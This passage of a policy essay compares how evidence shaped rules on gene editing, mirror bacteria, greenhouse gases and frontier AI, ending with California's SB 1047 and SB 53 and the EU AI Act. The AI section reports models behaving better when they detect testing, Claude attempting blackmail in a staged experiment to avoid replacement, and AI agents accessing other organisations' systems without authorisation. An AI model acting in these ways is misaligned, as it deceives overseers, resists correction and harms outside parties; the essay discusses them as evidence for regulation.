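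Category 1 moves the EU closer to the American principle of judging the product. No new experiment settled the question, but by 2026 governments were worried about food security and competition with other regions, and the farmers' organisations Copa and Cogeca called the law a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of GM crops, says the law deregulates most new GM organisms and points out that these plants still meet the EU's legal definition of a GM organism.

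### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things use one form almost exclusively. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to make mirror organisms themselves.

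Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that mirror bacteria might therefore evade both, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. Most antibiotics would not work against them either. They would have less to eat because many nutrients have the wrong handedness, but some bacteria need only simple nutrients that have no handedness.

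Nobody can make such an organism yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), the scientists who gave the warning estimated that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

The evidence is thus a prediction from established biology, and nobody should run the experiment that would decisively test it. Rowe and Martin could put polyoma DNA in bacteria inside a sealed laboratory because the likely worst outcome was some infected mice. Scientists can still safely test parts of the prediction. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) reports that early computer simulations support the claim about antibiotics, but that the claim about immune evasion is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand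 Fady, a biosecurity expert, told him that researchers could check the immune response without making a mirror organism.

Governments have begun to respond, starting with restrictions on funding. A US policy dated 20 July 2026 prohibits federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and a footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026). The CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, notes that stopping all such research by American organisations would require further legislation. The same gap existed in 1976, when companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the NIH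 guidelines.

There is no binding international ban on creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) argues that waiting for better evidence cannot work, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It calls for the United States to work with China on common restraint and to start on legislation and treaties now, since both take years.

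*Mirror Life*, an essay on the science blog archive Rogue Scholar, draws the opposite lesson from the history of genetic engineering. The disasters people predicted from recombinant DNA and GM crops never came, but the benefits did, so the essay recommends adapting the rules as the science develops. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting alarming predictions merely because experts make them, but it is less useful for judging what a ban would give up. A ban on recombinant DNA would have prevented the use of bacteria to make human insulin, whereas WHO sees few benefits from mirror organisms that chemists could not get by making mirror molecules directly.

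A dispute over the steps leading to a mirror organism could delay a law. Drug companies already use mirror-image components because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the mirror-image version of the machinery that makes a cell's proteins, would make such molecules much easier to produce, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists regard making a mirror ribosome as a red line. Others disagree about where to draw the line, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

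## Greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, steelworks, cattle and rice fields, and most economies would stop without fossil fuels. A ban on mirror bacteria, by contrast, would cost little because nobody makes them. Scientists have studied global warming more thoroughly than any other environmental risk, but governments have agreed to weaker international limits on greenhouse gases than on CFCs. Fossil fuels now release about two-thirds more carbon dioxide (CO₂) a year than in 1990.

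Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. CO₂ and other greenhouse gases absorb some of this radiation and send part of it back down. Scientists call the extra heating "radiative forcing" and measure it in watts per square metre. For CO₂ it is roughly

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Part of the CO₂ remains in the air for many centuries, so the temperature depends on how much people have emitted in total, wherever they emitted it.

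### Forty years of assessments

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of CO₂ in 1896. In 1979 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences whether the newer computer models were reliable. A panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared models from two American groups, which gave about 2°C and 4°C of warming for a doubling of CO₂. Allowing for error, the panel estimated 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C most likely. The foreword to the panel's report warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

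In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its three working groups cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to reduce emissions. The IPCC does not do its own research. Every five to eight years, hundreds of scientists review the published studies, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This approval process makes the summary cautious, but it also makes it hard for a government to reject the findings later.

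| Assessment | What governments did next |
|---|---|
| 1979, Charney: doubling CO₂ would cause about 3°C of warming | Nothing binding |
| 1990, IPCC: emissions will warm the planet, but it may take a decade or more to detect the effect | 1992 convention, with no binding limits |
| 1995, IPCC: the evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on climate | 1997 Kyoto Protocol, with binding limits for industrialised countries |
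| 2013, IPCC: at least 95 per cent likely that humans caused most of the warming since 1951 | 2015 Paris Agreement, with targets that each country chooses |
| 2021, IPCC: human influence on warming is "unequivocal" | A non-binding request for stronger targets |

The IPCC's 2021 report still gave 3°C as the best estimate of the warming from a doubling of CO₂, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The estimates of ozone loss in the 1970s and 1980s were much less stable. Climate scientists agree across borders and have access to officials, so Haas's theory would predict binding rules. But the climate treaties became less strict after 1997 as the scientists became more certain.

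### From Rio to Kyoto

Governments adopted the framework convention on climate change in 1992. It committed them in general terms to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate and encouraged industrialised countries to return their emissions to earlier levels. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), the convention contained no binding numerical targets mainly because the United States resisted them. The United States then became the first industrialised country to ratify it.

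In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate numerical limits for industrialised countries only. In July 1997, before the negotiators had finished, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the president should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. Sunstein points out that the second condition was almost impossible to meet, since even the ozone treaty had given developing countries extra time.

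The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. The United States was to cut by 7 per cent, Japan by 6 and the European Union by 8. Countries could trade their allowances. Unlike the ozone treaty, Kyoto had no trade restrictions against countries that did not join. A country that missed its target would face a larger cut in the next period, but it could negotiate its target for that period or leave the protocol.

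Some countries had to do little to meet their targets. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions, but the collapse of its economy had already reduced them to 70 per cent of that level, so it had allowances to sell. German emissions were already 10 per cent below their 1990 level because industry in the former East Germany had closed. American emissions, however, were rising, and by 2004 the United States would have needed to cut them by about a fifth to meet its target.

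President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, and President Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the Senate's 95–0 vote. Magraw (2008) points out in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* that senators never voted on the treaty itself, because neither president sent it to them, although people often describe the 95–0 vote as the Senate's rejection of Kyoto.

Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States. Using emissions data for 2003, Sunstein expected most EU members to miss their targets. Spain's emissions, for example, had risen by 42 per cent, when its limit allowed 15. But a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues in *Climate Policy* found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period had complied. Nine of them needed to buy allowances or credits, and the recession after 2008 made compliance easier. Canada, far above its limit, announced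 its withdrawal in 2011. The two largest emitters, China and the United States, were not bound by targets.

### What Paris requires

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 took the opposite approach and let each country set its own target, which is why almost every country joined. The parties share the aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but the agreement does not divide the necessary cuts among them.

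| | Binding duty | Left to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Submit a national target every five years | How large it is |
| Action | Pursue domestic measures that aim to achieve it | Which measures to choose; failing to reach the target is not itself a breach |
| Reporting | Report emissions and progress for expert review | Some detail, for developing countries that lack the capacity |
| Money | Developed countries must help developing ones | How much each gives |

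On the last day of the 2015 Paris climate conference, American diplomats noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They insisted on "should", because a binding duty would probably have required Senate approval. With that change, President Obama could join on his own authority. Under the agreement, a committee reviews compliance but may not punish anyone.

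The International Court of Justice narrowed this freedom somewhat in an advisory opinion of July 2025, holding that a country must take due care in setting its target and make that target as ambitious as it can. The opinion does not bind states directly, though national courts can draw on it. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their promises, and by about 2.8°C under existing policies.

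### Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto

The United States led the negotiations on ozone and resisted those on climate, while Britain did roughly the reverse. Sunstein argued that neither ideology nor concern for the environment explains this, because each country followed its own costs and benefits. Ronald Reagan, a Republican who disliked regulation, supported the Montreal Protocol, and no Democratic senator opposed the resolution of 1997. He set out the following figures for the United States:

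| $ billion | Montreal, all parties comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all parties comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and come from the EPA. The Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars, and Sunstein compiled them from a book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. By these estimates, each dollar spent on Montreal would bring Americans about $170 in benefits, and each dollar spent on Kyoto about four cents.

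The EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to prevent more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Kyoto's benefits were small. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because developing countries had no limits and past emissions would continue to warm the planet. They also expected 2.5°C of warming to cost the United States only 0.45 per cent of its national income and China 0.22 per cent, compared with 2.83 per cent for western Europe and 4.93 per cent for India. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's term for countries like the United States and China, the two largest emitters, was "draggers", meaning countries with low vulnerability to the environmental problem and high costs of reducing emissions.

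The cost estimate depended heavily on trading. Kyoto would cost the United States $91 billion if American companies could buy allowances anywhere in the world, and $852 billion if they could not buy any. The $325 billion figure assumes trade among industrialised countries. Estimates of household costs also varied widely. The Clinton administration first predicted that an average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein called the industry figures "wildly inflated" but noted that they received much publicity.

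The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable because of discounting, the method economists use to convert future money into today's. Damage of D dollars in t years, at a discount rate r, counts today as

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $23 today, compared with 76 cents at 5 per cent. Sunstein acknowledges that the American analysis of ozone used a relatively low rate, and that a lower rate would greatly increase the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases.

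Peter Orszag, then head of the Congressional Budget Office, and Terry Dinan raised a different objection in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008). They pointed out that Nordhaus and Boyer had represented catastrophes, such as a collapse of the Gulf Stream, by a single probability of losing a quarter of the world's income. This converts an uncertain but enormous loss into a small, certain one. People buy fire insurance even though premiums exceed the average loss, and Orszag and Dinan thought governments might reasonably pay to cut emissions for the same reason.

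Magraw, who worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001, doubted that such calculations had influenced its policy. The agencies disagreed too much to share one analysis. His other explanations included Congress's hostility to regulation and the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry. The Senate had also failed to approve the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, although the military, industry, environmental groups and two presidents supported it. In 2001, Bush reportedly told one of Magraw's staff that he would not sign Kyoto because it "wouldn't be cool".

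The dates support Magraw on one point, because the Senate voted five months before Kyoto was adopted and three years before Nordhaus and Boyer published their book. But Sunstein claims only that politicians had a rough sense of the costs and benefits, and the resolution's stated reasons were economic harm and the exemption of developing countries. Sunstein also concedes that the two treaties cannot fully test his theory. On his figures, Montreal was good for both the United States and the world, and Kyoto was bad for both, so a government that cared about everyone equally would have made the same choices.

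Costs have since changed more than American policy. Electricity from new solar farms became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. National cost alone does not explain American resistance, which should otherwise have weakened. Cheap solar power does not compensate the owners of coal mines and oil fields, who lose from any effective limit, and an oil company cannot give up its main product as easily as DuPont gave up CFCs.

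### What Exxon's scientists predicted

One of those companies, Exxon, had good forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that the company's researchers wrote or co-wrote. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature forecasts. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of the forecasts with models they built or ran, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

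Supran and colleagues converted the old graphs into numbers and compared them with the temperatures that thermometers later recorded. They counted a forecast as accurate if its difference from the observed trend was within the margin of statistical error. Ten of the 16 passed. A climate model can also fail this test because its users guessed wrongly how much CO₂ people would emit, which is a mistake about economics. A second test therefore compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing:

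implied warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF the change in forcing over the same years. Twelve of the 16 passed this test. On average, the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched independent models of the time.

The study also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100 per cent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent on the simpler test. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

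In public, the company emphasized doubt. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still citing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change. The company was manufacturing doubt, as Ethyl and DuPont had done to defend leaded petrol.

Two of the study's three authors had advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in them, and the University of Miami's record of the paper lists the Rockefeller Family Fund as a funder. But the documents are public, so other researchers can check the calculations. Five of the 12 documents with forecasts were published scientific papers, and the IPCC was telling governments much the same, so Exxon did not have knowledge that governments lacked. The company's campaign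 probably affected public opinion more than what officials knew, and the Senate could reject Kyoto's terms without doubting the science.

### Whether more research helps

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research often cannot settle disputes over greenhouse gases, because nature is complex enough to supply each side with sound facts that suit its position. An economist who studies the cost of energy and an ecologist who studies coral reefs can both be right, even though their findings favour different policies. Each new study also raises new questions, which opponents of regulation can present as reasons to wait. Sarewitz thinks rising CO₂ is controversial only because people's values and interests conflict, so they should argue about those openly.

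*The Trouble With Climate Science* (*Slate*, 2010) applied this argument to climate research, observing that the American dispute had become more bitter after 20 years and $25 billion of government-funded studies. That is consistent with Sarewitz's account but does not show that the research caused the bitterness. Oil companies and party politics may have caused it, and nobody knows how the dispute would have gone with less research.

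Ozone is a counterexample, because new measurements brought governments closer to agreement within two years after 1987. They already agreed that skin cancer was bad, and they could expect substitutes for CFCs. Research seems to help most when people disagree about the facts and the remedy is affordable. With climate change, people also disagree about how much to pay now for those who will live later and elsewhere, and measurements can't resolve that disagreement.

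### National laws that followed the evidence

Evidence had more legal force where a statute specified how officials must respond to it, as the Clean Air Act of 1970 did in the United States. Environmental groups asked the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused in 2003. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The EPA could refuse to regulate them only if it found that they did not endanger people or explained why the science was too uncertain to tell. It could not refuse merely because it preferred another policy.

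The EPA applied the endangerment standard, which the appeals court had interpreted broadly in the leaded petrol case, and relied largely on assessments by the IPCC and American scientific bodies. In December 2009 it found that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of present and future generations. The Act then required it to limit emissions from new vehicles. A climate bill failed in the Senate the following year, so federal limits came through the finding rather than new legislation. The appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

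Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 passed with only a handful of MPs against it. The government had proposed cutting emissions to 60 per cent below the 1990 level by 2050, but raised the figure to 80 per cent on the advice of the new expert Climate Change Committee. Parliament changed the target to net zero in 2019. Ministers must set emissions limits for each five-year period about 12 years in advance and publish plans to meet them. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the plans were inadequate. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, partly because gas and wind replaced coal. The parties no longer agree on the Act, and the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal it.

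The European Union chose to regulate CO₂ emissions through a market in allowances. An earlier proposal for a carbon tax had failed because taxes need every member state's consent, whereas a majority could adopt a trading system. Since 2005, power stations and large factories have had to hand in one allowance for each tonne of CO₂ they emit, and the EU reduces the total over time. A company now pays a fine of at least €100 for every tonne it fails to cover and still owes the allowance. Governments issued too many allowances at first, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. The EU has since reformed the system several times, and by 2024 emissions from these plants were about half their 2005 level. In January 2026 the EU also began applying a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, which protects EU producers much as the ozone treaty's trade limits protected that treaty's members.

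### The American reversal

President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, and President Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only other countries outside the agreement. Because President Obama had joined without Senate approval, his successors could leave without it. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention and the IPCC.

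On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency's main argument was that the Clean Air Act, as it now reads the law, gives it no power to address global climate change by regulating vehicles (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*). It cited two Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for regulations of great economic importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

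The EPA's scientific argument changed between the proposal and the final rule. In 2025 the agency relied on a draft report by the Climate Working Group, five researchers recruited by the Department of Energy who were sceptical of mainstream climate science. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine replied that September that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger. In the final rule, the EPA said it was not relying on the report. It argued instead that regulating American vehicles would be "futile" because it would hardly affect the world's climate, reasoning that could exempt any single source of emissions from regulation.

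In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a law professor who once argued for the EPA's present reading of the Clean Air Act calls the agency's case weak, because the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007 and said in *Loper Bright* that its earlier interpretations of statutes still stand. The repeal could also hurt oil companies. They have argued in court that the Act bars states and cities from suing them over climate damage, which is harder to maintain if the Act does not cover climate change.

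Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February in the federal appeals court in Washington. A coalition that includes 24 states and 10 cities followed in March. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), by a blogger who supports the repeal, reports that the court's order of 22 April set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. On 29 July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. In their motion, which Menton quotes in a later post, they complained that the EPA based its futility argument on methods and data it had not previously disclosed. Menton suspects them of delaying until a new president can reverse the repeal in 2029. By mid-August the court had set no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a blog that disputes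 mainstream climate science.

The grounds for the ruling will matter as much as who wins. If the courts strike down only the futility analysis, the EPA can try again with a better one. If they uphold the repeal on that analysis alone, a later administration could restore the finding. But if the Supreme Court decides that the Clean Air Act does not cover climate change, the EPA could not use the Act to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles, however strong the evidence, unless Congress amended the law.

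## Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Climate scientists had decades of measurements before governments agreed on the first binding limits on greenhouse gases. Lawmakers acted sooner on frontier AI, with much less evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to the technology, in November 2022. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws for developers of the most capable models. These laws mainly require companies to assess the risks of their models, publish some of what they find and report serious incidents. Companies generally do not need permission to release a model.

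### Who produces the evidence

In May 2023 several hundred AI experts, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They were reasoning about future systems, and other experts thought the warning far-fetched. Researchers have since tried to measure how close existing models are to posing the dangers that worried the signatories.

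Researchers study what frontier AI models can do mainly through capability evaluations, in which they give a model a set of tasks, such as solving a problem in a virology experiment or breaking into a practice computer network. Developers run most of these tests themselves and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Independent groups such as METR, a research non-profit, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test some models, but they usually depend on the developer for access before release.

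The American laws are based mostly on results from the first half of 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help beginners create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Companies have since released much more capable models.

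A high score on a written test does not show that a beginner could make a weapon in a laboratory. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. But the exercise had no comparison group working without chatbots. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

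Tests can also underestimate the danger. Bommasani and colleagues reported that models can often detect when someone is testing them, and might then behave better than in ordinary use. Some experiments are very artificial. In one of Anthropic's, researchers told Claude that an engineer who was having an affair was about to replace it, and the model tried to blackmail him. The experiment showed that this behaviour was possible, but not how often it would occur outside a test.

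Outsiders' ability to check the evidence varies by source:

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Developers | Anyone can repeat some tests on a released model, but few people can test earlier versions or remove the safeguards |
| Independent evaluations | Research groups and government institutes | Other testers, if the developer gives them similar access |
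| International AI Safety Report | A group of experts whom governments support | Any reader can follow the references, though some lead back to company data |
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts whom the General Assembly appointed | Governments and other scientists, from the published reports |
| Incident reports | Developers and the organisations affected | Investigators who obtain the computer records |

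The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, so the experts can work faster, but governments can also ignore the report more easily.

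The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, found clear evidence that AI already causes some harms, including scams, fake intimate images and violations of privacy. The evidence for large-scale hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control was growing but still unclear. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months. Frontier AI laws mainly address these less certain dangers, so legislators faced what the report calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

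The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel reports every year on the opportunities and risks of AI but may not recommend particular policies.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests. Until then, most evidence about loss of control came from staged experiments that could not affect anyone outside the laboratory. These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and revealed a possible harm, but the companies and their victims usually knew about them before the public did. They also happened too late to explain the laws in California, New York and the European Union, although they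 have influenced the proposals now before Congress.

### The veto of SB 1047

California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, made the first American attempt at a binding law. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill, SB 1047, that covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have required outside audits and created a state board to issue guidance and update the rules.

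OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Bengio supported it. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom said he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of how the technology was developing.

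In his veto message, Newsom thus presented the dispute as partly about evidence. He then asked three academics to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. At this stage, the request could have been a way to delay a law or justify the veto, as Haas warned such requests can be.

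### The California report

The final report appeared on 17 June 2025, after outside experts had reviewed a draft. Bommasani and colleagues did not support or oppose any bill. They argued that sound policy could use predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. For example, they pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great damage without seeing one explode.

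Bommasani and colleagues took one of their historical lessons from the early internet, whose designers had built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make computers more secure. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and disrupted 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Morris was convicted under a 1986 law, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained. Bommasani and colleagues concluded, much as Collingridge had argued, that governments should encourage safe designs early, before others depend on the technology.

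Their second example was tobacco. By the 1950s studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and companies' own research confirmed the danger, but the industry paid for public statements that emphasized uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. A proposal in South Dakota would have added a skull and crossbones, but weaker federal rules overrode the states' efforts. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the states for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

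The third example was the energy industry. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, thought that carbon dioxide in the air could increase by 25 per cent by 2000. They warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after its own task force heard a warning that climate change could halt economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues thought this history supported using simulations as evidence and independently checking companies' claims. They said they were not accusing AI companies of sharing the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

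The recommendations followed closely from these examples. The academics wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models. They also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, like those regulators use for medicines. They did not propose that a state agency approve models before release, as the FDA does with drugs.

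### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In the statute's findings, the California Legislature refers to the experts' report and its account of advances in AI capabilities (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* calls SB 53 the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems.

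The law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Brookings claimed that no existing model had reached this threshold, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had estimated that some had. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, decide what safeguards to use and protect their models from theft. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction,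 a cyberattack or other serious crime carried out by a model without human supervision, or a model that escapes control.

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. This makes the company's own pledge binding, but the law does not set a safety standard for these frameworks. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

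Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. They may not punish certain employees for disclosing serious dangers. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks of models they use internally, though the public cannot see these.

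### What legislators removed

SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047 from the start. Legislators strengthened it in July 2025, then weakened it again before the final vote:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 as law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or cost threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
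| Very risky models | Ban on release | Developer explains why it released the model | No ban or specific duty to explain |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer discloses whether it can | No specific rule |
| Outside audits | Required | Annual from 2030 | Not required |
| Who updates the scope | A new state board | The Attorney General | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
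| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of computing for training, then 30 per cent | $10 million | $1 million |

In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* and dated September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the later cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. At least one change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic incident, which in the July version was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured.

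Between the veto and SB 53, companies reported that their models were becoming more dangerous, yet SB 53 was less strict than SB 1047. Better evidence alone therefore does not explain the change. SB 53 also still applied only to very large models, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most specifically. This is defensible because a crude threshold does less harm when a company that crosses it only has to publish documents. But the duties changed much more than the threshold, which suggests that the cost to companies mattered at least as much as the scientific objection.

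Industry support also fits Stigler's theory. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do, so the law cost them little and imposed the same duties on less careful competitors. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Before the law, however, the companies were free to abandon these practices, and the legislature found that some developers were not reporting enough.

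A less noticed cut affects the kind of incident that occurred in 2026. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to report any loss of control that caused injury or financial damage. The final law requires a report only if someone is killed or hurt, or if the incident amounts to a catastrophe. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only where this clearly increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 might therefore not require a developer to report that its AI agent broke into another company's computers. The experts had recommended incident reports partly to give lawmakers early warning, and the narrower definition makes the reports less useful for this.

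### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Any provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

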